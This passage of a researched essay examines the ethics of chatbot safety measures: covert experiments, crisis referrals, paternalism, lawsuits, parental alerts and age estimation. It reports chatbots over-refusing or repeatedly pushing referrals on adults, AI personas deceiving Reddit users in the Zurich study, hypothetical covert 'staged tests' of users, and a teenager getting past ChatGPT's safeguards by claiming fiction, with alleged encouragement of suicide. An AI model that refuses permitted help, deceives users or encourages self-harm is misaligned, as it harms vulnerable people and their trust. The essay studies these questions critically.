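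The risks were not obviously minimal either. A woman who had been raped might have confided in the invented survivor and later learned that she had been talking to a language model. The forum also suffered, because its members now have more reason to doubt that they are talking to people.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, as a "disclosure step", and the moderators informed the members on April 26, 2025. This was a kind of debriefing, but it came too late for anyone to avoid the experiment. Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit also issued formal legal demands. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, arguing that the findings were too important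 to suppress. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities in advance.

Some critics of the Zurich study still want more experiments on platforms. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the study unethical but defend experiments that researchers conduct openly.

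### The case for testing without telling

Companies change their services constantly and seldom ask anyone first. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) use this fact to defend A/B tests in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Suppose it would be acceptable for a company to show all its users banner A or to show them all banner B, and nobody knows which is better. If the company shows A to a random half and B to the other, every user sees a banner that the company could have shown them anyway. Users also lose no choice, since they never had a say over the banner. The only difference is that the company learns which banner works better.

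In one real case, the education company Pearson gave some schools a version of its software that encouraged students as they solved problems, and gave others a version that did not. The public criticised the experiment, although apparently nobody had objected to the earlier software, which also offered no encouragement. Students who received no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, it might have made its software worse without finding out. In a talk about the same research, Meyer (2019) went further and argued that organisations such as hospitals, schools and businesses often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

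Meyer and colleagues tested whether people object to comparisons of acceptable options, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Some participants read that he had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, others that he put up posters, and others that he ran an experiment to compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35, and the experiment 2.74.

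The researchers found the same pattern in six of seven scenarios outside medical care, including the design of driverless cars and the recruitment of health workers. The exception was basic income. Healthcare professionals reacted much like everyone else. When the researchers analysed participants' comments in four of the studies, 18% of those who had read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a single policy did so, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

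*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert alone is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that serves one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The paper reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, comparing people's ratings of each experiment with an estimate of how they would have rated the option they liked less. The averages were nearly the same, at 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less popular options.

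They had to estimate this because each participant in the original studies had rated only one option. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, therefore asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they personally liked less. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Opinion was divided, though, with 44% ranking the experiment worst of the three options and 37% ranking it best.

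Another team ran one direct replication and six looser ones, and concluded that experiment aversion "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct replication reproduced the effect perfectly, and that the other six changed the scenarios and the questions. Some people do seem to dislike the comparison itself, but how many seems to depend heavily on how the researcher describes it.

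None of this settles whether people are wrong to object to tests they aren't told about. Someone who accepts an untested policy but objects to a test of it could become consistent by accepting both or by objecting to both. Meyer and colleagues themselves say that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before an organisation imposes an untested policy.

Their defence also works only when the company could honestly give either version to everybody. The Zurich study fails this condition, because no forum could acceptably have all its members argue with invented rape survivors. An experiment by the dating site OkCupid also fails it because, as Dietvorst and colleagues point out, the site lied to customers about how well they matched. Facebook's experiment is harder to judge. Its News Feed already filtered posts, so users had no right to see every one, but few would have accepted a permanent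 version that hid their friends' good news. Koko's test meets the condition if users received the notices that Morris described. OpenAI called ChatGPT's safety routing a test, but the objection that subscribers were not getting the model they had selected would apply equally to a permanent feature.

A comparison is also harder to notice than an ordinary change. Users can discuss a banner and complain together if a company rewords it for everyone, but if only a random half see the new wording, they may not realise that anything has changed. A company can largely fix this by announcing that it compares versions of its safety features, listing what kinds of things it tests and publishing the results. Users would then know about the practice but not which group they were in, so the announcement would rarely spoil the test.

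### Withholding a crisis response from half of users

Five years before its GPT-3 test, Koko ran a trial that raises the harder question of whether a company may withhold a new response from a random half of people in crisis to learn if it works. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned 39,450 people who joined Koko over six weeks in 2017 to one of two groups. Classifiers, with human moderators for the less certain cases, later flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis.

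Koko gave all 1,580 users a list of helplines. It also asked the 775 in the treatment group how likely they were to use it. Those who did not answer "very likely" could choose what was holding them back and read a short reply. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the helplines. Among the 41% who answered, use was 23% higher in the group offered the new message. Researchers planning a similar trial took this to mean that about 49% of that group had used a helpline, compared with 39% of the other group. The result is encouraging for such an inexpensive measure, but it relies on people's own reports, and those who didn't reply were slightly more likely to be at high risk.

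I think the design was fair to the control group, because they received the help Koko already gave everyone and nobody yet knew whether the new message would do any good. It could have irritated people who had just said they wanted to die, and driven some of them away.

Well-meant offers of help can cause harm. In a trial published in 2022, Gregory Simon and colleagues compared usual care with two extra offers for patients at risk of suicide. One was regular outreach and follow-up by care managers, and the other was an online programme that taught four skills for coping with distress. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, patients offered the online programme harmed themselves more often than those who received only usual care. The clinics might never have discovered this if they had introduced the programme for everyone. Launching an untested crisis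 response for all users exposes twice as many people to an unknown risk as a trial that gives it to half of them, even though it may look more generous.

Such a trial is justified only if it is uncertain which response works better. A company that already has good evidence that a response prevents suicides should not withhold that response to get a more precise estimate of its effect. During a trial, the company should check the results and stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. Comparing a helpline notice with no notice would be much harder to defend than Koko's trial, and a company covered by California's SB 243 could not lawfully do it, because the law requires a referral to a crisis service.

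Consent is the weakest part of Koko's trial. The company relied on its terms and conditions, which allowed it to collect posts and share them for research. Its users averaged 18 years old in a separate survey, so many people in the trial were probably minors.

A trial at a Dutch suicide prevention helpline showed that researchers can ask users for consent first. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan to test similar messages on people taking an anonymous self-test on the helpline's website. Visitors would first read an information letter and give their consent, and nobody under 16 could take part. A medical ethics committee approved the plan, and the researchers then ran the trial (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024).

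A chatbot company couldn't copy this exactly. People who visit a helpline's website to test themselves for suicidal thoughts already expect questions about them, but someone who has just told a chatbot that he wants to die might close the app if it showed him a consent form. The company could instead ask users when they join, or at some other calm moment, whether they are willing to take part in trials of safety features, and leave out anyone who says no. The volunteers might differ from other users, which would make the results less general, but this would still be much better than relying on the terms of service.

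If even that would make an important trial impossible, a waiver could be justified for a small change to a message's wording, provided that everyone keeps the existing help and an independent committee agrees. Debriefing would need some care, because a person who survived a crisis may not want a message telling her that she was in the half that received less support. Publishing the results, and telling users their group if they ask, would respect her interest in knowing without forcing the news on her.

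### Staged tests

The experiments so far were designed to study people in general. A company could also test a particular user by having its chatbot ask him a probing question or present him with a false situation to find out what he intends.

Two hypothetical cases show what a staged test might involve. In the first, a chatbot tells the novelist that it could make the letter to the sister more convincing if it knew where the writer was sitting and what was on the table. This is presented as editorial advice, but its real purpose is to find out whether she has pills in front of her. In the second, a man has been writing angrily about his former employer. The chatbot falsely offers to put him in touch with someone who sells guns without a background check, to see whether he accepts.

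The published descriptions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety systems discussed earlier do not include staged tests of this kind, and no case at another consumer AI company is widely known. This is only weak evidence that no company has run one, because users would not notice a successful covert test and so could not report it. The Zurich researchers did present false situations to unaware people, but they were measuring persuasion rather than trying to detect danger, and they were not part of the platform.

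Closer precedents exist outside consumer AI. In 2013, staff at the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes posed in chat rooms as a computer-generated ten-year-old girl, and the charity gave police the details of about 1,000 men who had offered money for webcam sex. Some US police forces have since bought access to AI personas, made by the company Massive Blue, that talk to suspects online.

Staged tests on chatbot users differ from mystery shopping, although a company might use the comparison to defend them. In mystery shopping, a shop pays someone to pose as a customer and report on the service. This tests employees on work they are paid to do, and their employer can tell them in advance that such visits happen. A chatbot user has no job to do for the company and is, if anything, its customer.

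Police stings are more similar, since they also use a false situation to reveal a person's intentions. They can be justified when the crime is serious and hard to detect otherwise, as with the men in the chat rooms. But a sting can create the intention it is meant to reveal. In 1992 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer who ordered an illegal magazine after government agents had spent 26 months tempting him by post. The government had not proved that he was inclined to commit the crime before agents approached him.

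This danger is greater with a chatbot that people trust and confide in. If the angry man says yes to the imaginary gun seller, the company can't know whether he would have looked for a gun on his own, and the chatbot may have made violence seem more practical to him. Police who run stings also answer to courts, where a defendant can challenge what they did, but a user whose account is closed after a staged test might never learn about it. A company with real evidence that someone is planning an attack should take it to the police, who have the authority to investigate, rather than run its own sting.

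Almost none of these problems arise when a doctor who is worried about a patient asks him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. The patient knows what she is asking and why, and he can refuse to answer. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no sign that asking increases suicidal thoughts, though many people fear that the question could plant the idea.

Automated services can also question users openly. In its 2017 trial, Koko told flagged users that it was concerned they might be in crisis and asked what was troubling them most. If a user's concerns were serious, it then asked about suicidal thoughts, past attempts and current plans, using questions adapted from a national suicide helpline. Users could also reply that the software had misunderstood them.

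A chatbot could likewise ask the novelist whether the letter is only for her book or also about herself. She could answer in a sentence and go back to work. A user in danger might lie, as he might to a doctor, so the company should not treat a denial as proof that he is safe. In Koko's trial, 281 people said they were not in crisis, yet about 41% of those who answered the later survey reported using one of the crisis services.

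## Paternalism and interventions for the user's own good

When a user tells a chatbot that he doesn't want help, the company can accept that or keep trying to help. If it keeps trying, it puts its own view of what is good for him ahead of his. Philosophers call this paternalism, and they disagree about how to define it and when it is justified.

### Dworkin's three conditions

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by leaving it undone, if all three of these conditions hold:

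1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented.
3. The first person does it only because he believes it will be good for the other.

The table applies the conditions to five things a chatbot company might do. The locked feature is an invented example in which the company switches off voice conversations for a paying adult because it thinks she has grown too attached to the chatbot.

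| Measure | Interferes? | Without consent? | Only for her good? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline notice | No | Usually | Partly | No |
| Softened answer, not disclosed | Yes, if she has a right to know | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Refusal | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
| Advice to go to sleep | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Locked feature | Yes, since she paid for it | Yes, unless she set the limit herself | Mainly | Yes |

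Dworkin thinks that a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and a helpline notice is similar. But he counts withholding information as a clear case of interference if the person has a right to it. The novelist has a good claim to know when the company has softened an answer, so softening it secretly probably counts as interference.

Refusals are harder to classify as paternalistic. Dworkin imagines a father who distrusts his daughter's handling of money and leaves her share to her sibling to spend on her behalf. The daughter had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that her father interfered with her liberty. A user likewise has no general right to a chatbot's help, and she can ask for help elsewhere.

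*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of Reddit users have described Claude urging them to rest, in one case at 8:30 in the morning. Some found it thoughtful and others found it annoying. An Anthropic employee called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. The advice doesn't stop users from continuing, and apparently nobody at the company decided that Claude should give it for users' good. OpenAI deliberately added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, but users can dismiss those too.

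Most of these measures also protect the company, so they would not be paternalistic if the word "only" in the third condition were read strictly. Dworkin himself asks whether the word is too strong, and it probably is. Otherwise a company could escape the charge of paternalism by having a selfish motive as well as a kind one.

### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling or punishing him, though it is a good reason to argue with him, persuade him or plead with him. On this principle, a chatbot may urge a user to call a helpline, as long as it lets the user decide.

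Mill allowed others to stop people who don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

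Mill applied the same reasoning to poisons, which people buy for many innocent purposes. He approved of warning labels, since no buyer could want to be unaware that a substance was dangerous. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. A helpline notice is like the label, while making the novelist prove that she is writing a book before the chatbot will answer her would be more like the certificate.

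Mill was writing about the law and the pressure of public opinion, and a company that declines to answer a question isn't compelling anyone. But his distinction between warning people and preventing them from acting still matters for a service they rely on every day, particularly if its competitors have similar rules.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the bridge example into a general position in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, as Arneson (1998) explains in *Paternalism*, interference can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Ignorance, pressure, drink or severe distress can make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg also allowed a brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. If the man on the bridge knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him, whereas a hard paternalist may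 sometimes stop him.

Feinberg argues that the more is at stake in a choice, the more voluntary it must be before others have to respect it. Nobody should interfere when someone wastes an evening on a whim, but others may demand much stronger evidence of a settled, informed decision before they let someone do something fatal.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, hoped to avoid the conflict. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people are more likely to choose what serves their own goals, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Critics object that many nudges work without people noticing them, or exploit people's habit of choosing whatever is easiest.

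Neither objection applies to a helpline banner, because the user can see it and understand its purpose. Softening an answer is not a nudge. It removes the fuller answer, and the user can't choose to get it back because she doesn't know it existed.

### The insult to the user's judgement

Some philosophers think that the main wrong in paternalism is an insult to the person's judgement, and that the loss of liberty is secondary. Jonathan Quong holds that a paternalist makes a negative judgement about someone's ability to look after her own interests, and that treating an adult this way, even briefly, denies her equal status. Seana Shiffrin holds that a paternalist substitutes his judgement for another person's on a matter that is properly hers to decide. In one of Shiffrin's examples, someone refuses to help a friend put up shelves because she thinks the friend relies on others too much. The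 friend loses no liberty and had no right to the help, but she can still reasonably object to the motive.

This view explains why a refusal can feel paternalistic even if it doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition. If a chatbot won't discuss the letter to the sister because the company thinks the subject is bad for the novelist, the company has made a decision about her book that was hers to make.

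Nicolas Cornell takes the idea further in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015). He thinks that an act is paternalistic if it expresses that the actor knows better than the other person, whatever the actor's motive. On this view, Claude's bedtime advice might count as paternalistic although no one at Anthropic intended it. *On the expressive theory of paternalism* finds elements of the same view in Shiffrin and Quong.

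But a negative judgement can be correct. A man who takes the car keys from a drunk friend thinks the friend can't make a good decision about driving, and he is right. It is hard to see how acting on a well-founded belief could be wrong just because the belief is unflattering. Fox (2019) also criticises the search for an insult unique to paternalism, arguing that it leads to odd results. Even if an intervention is insulting, that may matter less than saving a life.

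Whether users feel insulted depends a great deal on what the chatbot says. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man had told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found such advice "infantilizing", since he obviously knew he could see a doctor. A woman with a disability said that suggestions to take a walk ignored her circumstances and could make her distress worse.

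Another man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice.

The survey participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) above the short-term ones (3.49), which fits the experience of the man who changed his mind. These are small differences in a small sample. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, and only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal themselves.

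Softer wording did not always help. One participant, a woman with a disability, preferred a blunt refusal because she could tell that the chatbot had refused. A gentle change of subject was harder to spot, and over time she found it harder to trust the chatbot's other answers. Several participants instead wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused.

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to make refusals more supportive by telling a language model to decline warmly, suggest a small step the person could take, point to professional help and end on a hopeful note. On 500 test prompts about subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence, the average score rose 28.1%, from about 72 to 92 out of 100. The largest gain was in referrals to outside help.

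Another AI model scored the replies, and its scores agreed moderately well with those of two human raters. It gave marks for features the instructions required, including a referral and a recognisable psychological technique. The result therefore shows that a model can follow the instructions, but not that people in distress feel better after reading its replies. When the researchers trained the model on such replies, it almost always refused and gave a referral, but its replies became less relevant to what the person had written, which would probably further annoy the man who was told to see a doctor.

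### The argument for intervening in a suspected crisis

Few people would worry about insulting a user if his life were in immediate danger. A company could defend intervening as follows:

1. Someone who writes about wanting to die may not be choosing freely.
2. If she dies, nobody can undo it.
3. An intervention such as a helpline notice intrudes on her very little.
4. A small intrusion is justified if it might prevent an irreversible loss that the person may not have freely chosen.
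5. So the company may intervene when it suspects a crisis.

Besides the novelist, another test of this argument would be a man of 60 who mentions calmly that he sometimes wishes he would not wake up. He has had such thoughts for years and sees a therapist about them. He knows the helpline number but does not want to call it, and tonight he would like to talk about his garden.

There is good reason to doubt that people in a crisis are choosing freely. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a study of 515 people whom others had stopped from ending their lives at an American bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The study had no comparison group, and holding someone back is very different from showing them a phone number, but it suggests that the wish to die often passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a reason for intervening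 that does not depend on consequences alone. Since we all know we could become depressed, we might all agree to let others intervene briefly to find out whether depression is driving our decision.

The novelist has not chosen to die, but the company can't be sure of that. Feinberg would therefore allow it to show her a notice or ask her directly in order to find out. Once she has explained about the book, the company needs a new reason to keep interrupting her.

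The 60-year-old has not chosen to die either, only not to call a helpline. That choice may be voluntary even if depression distorts his thoughts about death. He already has a therapist and knows what the helpline offers. If the company treated his refusal as a symptom, any refusal would seem to prove that he needed help. He could be calm and still be at risk, so the chatbot can reasonably ask whether anything is different tonight.

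Because death is irreversible, the company is justified in acting on fairly weak evidence. But it also has to consider how likely the man is to die, and whether intervening could make his death more likely. If he gets a phone number every time he is honest about how he feels, he may stop telling anyone, which could also lead to his death.

Whether the intrusion is small depends on the measure and how often the company repeats it. One banner takes the novelist a few seconds to read, but softened answers could spoil her book, and an unexpected police visit is a large intrusion for anyone. Offering the man help once is considerate, but by the tenth offer in the same conversation, the chatbot is no longer responding to what he says.

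The argument therefore supports a visible notice or an open question for both users. It gives much less support to repeating the notice after a clear answer, and it does not support secretly changing what the chatbot tells them. It also depends on the assumption that the intervention might work, which none of the premises establishes.

### What chatbots do when users decline help

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to users like the 60-year-old. The study ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a statement about suicide, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to act that day. The simulated user declined each time the chatbot recommended outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval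 history.

All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. They differed widely in how often they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, continuing after an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued after an average of 9.94 out of a possible ten. Eight of the chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

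A chatbot can stop recommending a helpline and still ask about the user's safety. The four Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply after a refusal. By contrast, Gemini 3.7 Flash returned to its referral in 99.3% of conversations after the user had changed the subject, but asked about his safety in only 0.7% of its replies at that stage. Some chatbots did both, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which kept recommending a helpline through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

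For the 60-year-old, Claude's approach seems more respectful, because it accepts his decision about the helpline and still takes his state of mind seriously. But the chatbots that stopped recommending other people sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A man who has told a chatbot that it is the only one he can talk to may need gentle encouragement to talk to someone else.

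In 8,818 replies, the chatbots urged the user to seek help he did not want, but they asked what was stopping him in only 173 (2%) of them. This is surprising because Koko's trial in 2017 increased reported use of helplines by asking people that question and answering their worries. Asking is also less paternalistic than repeating the advice, because it treats the refusal as a decision the user may have reasons for.

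The chatbots persisted only slightly longer when the danger was more serious. On average, they continued for 1.26 more refusals when the user had stated an intention to act than when he had expressed a passive wish to be dead. The odds that they would return to the subject later were about ten times higher, which is a more sensible response to the greater danger. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. The researchers don't know why, and they leave open how persistent a chatbot ought to be.

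The script repeated stock refusals, whereas real users would explain themselves, change their minds or get angry. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps, so the tests of Claude did not include the banner the novelist would see.

People at risk do not always want what others might want for them. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says he is thinking about killing himself. The most popular reply acknowledged what he had said and then listed crisis services. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting him to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8%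 ranked last.

The researchers scored how strongly each person preferred crisis services or a human over a longer, more personal conversation with the chatbot. The average score was +1.30 among people with no recent suicidal thoughts, +0.54 among those with recent suicidal thoughts, and +0.07, or almost no preference, among those with at least two signs of high risk. This complicates the idea that everyone would agree to an intervention in advance, because people who have come closer to needing one seem less willing to agree.

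Some of their reasons are practical. One in five participants feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried about leaving him alone if admitted to a hospital, a problem that a helpline number would not solve.

Survey participants strongly approved of chatbots suggesting professional or crisis support, but those who had received such suggestions more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, because people with close friends may be more likely both to get the suggestion and to act on it. Still, companies could cheaply test whether suggesting a friend works better than suggesting a helpline.

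Anthropic has published more about Claude's replies than about its banner. In its tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. That is reassuring for researchers, but the figure does not cover fiction. Anthropic also had newer models continue real conversations that older ones had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

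The same announcement does not report how often the classifier is right, how many people use the services in the banner, or whether they are safer afterwards. The banner can direct people to services in more than 170 countries, so it could plausibly help many of them. But its benefit is still unmeasured, so the main argument for showing it is that it burdens users little.

### Treating adults as adults

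AI companies say that they want to respect adults' choices. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's internal phrase for this was "Treat our adult users like adults". As an example, he wrote that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. A month later he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

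Models do not always behave this way, even when nobody's life is at risk. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) sent three chatbots a short series of messages from a 30-year-old who has had a terrible day and feels that others look down on her. In one version, she then asks which luxury item would make her look impressive. In others, she asks how to meet famous people, or how to lose weight, mentioning appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

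Claude did not help her pursue the request as a way to gain status in any of its 300 conversations. In the luxury version, it gave no shopping advice, and its replies contained an average of four questions. GPT 5.4 gave this kind of help in 91% of conversations and Grok 4.1 in 99%, although both usually added that the purchase or change would not solve her real problem.

Lee thinks both approaches fail, because one withholds what the user asked for and the other encourages her to look for self-worth in the wrong place. Lee recommends answering the question and adding a single remark that allows for another way of seeing things. This seems right for the handbag, at least. Buying one after a bad day is an ordinary choice, and a chatbot can tell an adult that it may not help and still answer her question. Appetite suppressants carry medical risks, so a chatbot has better reason to slow down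 and ask about them.

Bereaved families, by contrast, have complained that OpenAI did far too little. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never ended the conversation or alerted anyone.

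OpenAI denied responsibility. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. The New York Times reported that he sometimes did this by claiming his questions were for a story, an idea ChatGPT had given him.

If both sides' figures are right, the software detected the danger hundreds of times and responded mostly by repeating its advice. The case also shows why a company can't accept every claim that a request is for a novel. The software could discuss a character's thoughts and the people she leaves behind while withholding practical details that would help a reader copy her. The novelist would lose very little, since a good chapter rarely depends on such details.

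Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him during an hours-long conversation on the night he died. CNN, which reviewed the chat, reported that the chatbot first gave him a helpline number after about four and a half hours.

The families accuse the chatbot of encouraging or assisting a death, and they accuse the company of failing to step in. Only the second charge implies that the company should have acted paternalistically. Respect for autonomy is no defence to the charge of encouragement, because Mill's principle protects a person's freedom to act but doesn't require anyone to urge him on. A company that stops its own product from doing so isn't taking over his decisions.

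The charge that the company failed to step in implies that it should have overridden, or at least questioned, what the user wanted. In Adam's case, stepping in would not conflict with Mill, who never extended his principle to children. In Zane Shamblin's case, soft paternalism still gives a strong reason to intervene, because a young man in acute distress in the middle of the night is much more like the man on the bridge than like the 60-year-old talking about his garden.

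Lawsuits could also push companies towards the wrong kind of intervention. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that a company facing claims over any conversation that ends badly will show a helpline number at the first hint of sadness, or end the chat. Some people feel ashamed when this happens, and those who already know the number may give up on being heard. The article proposes protecting companies from liability when they seriously try to help.

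This is an opinion piece and does not measure how liability has changed chatbots. The concern about reflexive notices fits what Tang's participants described. But broad protection from liability would weaken one of the few ways families can find out what a company knew. Courts could instead ask whether the company responded sensibly to the warning signs it had. Under that test, repeating the same referral a hundred times would not count as a hundred separate attempts to help.

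### Children and their parents

Mill thought that people who still need others to take care of them must be protected "against their own actions as well as against external injury". He left it to the law to set the age at which this protection ends. A company therefore doesn't need the same justification for stopping a 13-year-old as for stopping the novelist, but it still needs to show that the measure is good for the child. A 17-year-old can judge much more for herself than a 10-year-old, even though the law treats both as minors.

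Altman's September 2025 plan for teenagers was far stricter than his plan for adults. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. This would have prevented Adam from using the excuse he used. It would also stop a 16-year-old whose friend has died by suicide from writing a story about it with ChatGPT, which might be one of the better ways for her to cope.

At the end of that month OpenAI introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can restrict certain features or set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. If the system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the conversation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI notifies the parent by email, text message or phone alert, without sending the whole conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false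 alarm, but said it preferred this to staying silent.

Most parents would want such a notice, and many could help their child more than any chatbot could. But some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. A notice could put a girl in more danger if she has told ChatGPT that her father hits her, or that she is gay and her family would throw her out. Reviewers should read the conversation for signs that home is unsafe, and contact someone other than the parents if it is.

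Notices to parents may also discourage teenagers from confiding in the chatbot at all. In a 2002 study, Diane Reddy and colleagues asked 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking contraception. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. The study was about contraception, not suicide, and people don't always do what they predict. But the size of the effect suggests that a company should tell teenagers exactly what would lead to a notice, so that they don't assume their parents will hear about it whenever they mention feeling sad.

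### Estimating everyone's age

A company can't give teenagers extra protection unless it knows which users they are, and teenagers can lie about their age, so some companies estimate the age of all their users. OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in most countries in January 2026. Its model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the service over time. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as a teenager until they prove their age, for example with a selfie that an outside company checks.

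Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. In late 2025 its classifiers flagged users who said in a conversation that they were under 18, and the company was developing another to detect subtler signs. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor may lose her whole account at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI she would lose only some features.

Little evidence has been published on how often the system makes mistakes. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement did not include an error rate. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, though OpenAI may have improved it since. The company would also need to publish how often the system classifies adults as minors. OpenAI can reduce either error by accepting more of the other, and treating doubtful cases as minors means that more adults are misclassified.

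Estimating age from faces is also imprecise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph. On one large set of photos, the most accurate was wrong by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. The programs were almost always less accurate for women than for men. With an average error of three years, a program cannot reliably distinguish 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, so young adults are the most likely to have to show an identity document.

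Storing those documents creates a new risk that they will be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers had attacked a company that handled some of its customer support, and that they may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had submitted the photos in disputes about their age, so the adults among them had taken on this risk only to prove that they did not need protection.

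Dworkin calls a measure impure paternalism when it restricts more people than it is meant to protect. Age estimation is an example, because it examines every adult to identify minors. Such measures can be acceptable. Adults put up with child-resistant caps on medicine bottles, which inconvenience everybody but save some children's lives. Age estimation intrudes more on privacy than these caps do, because it can involve analyzing users' habits or asking for their passports.

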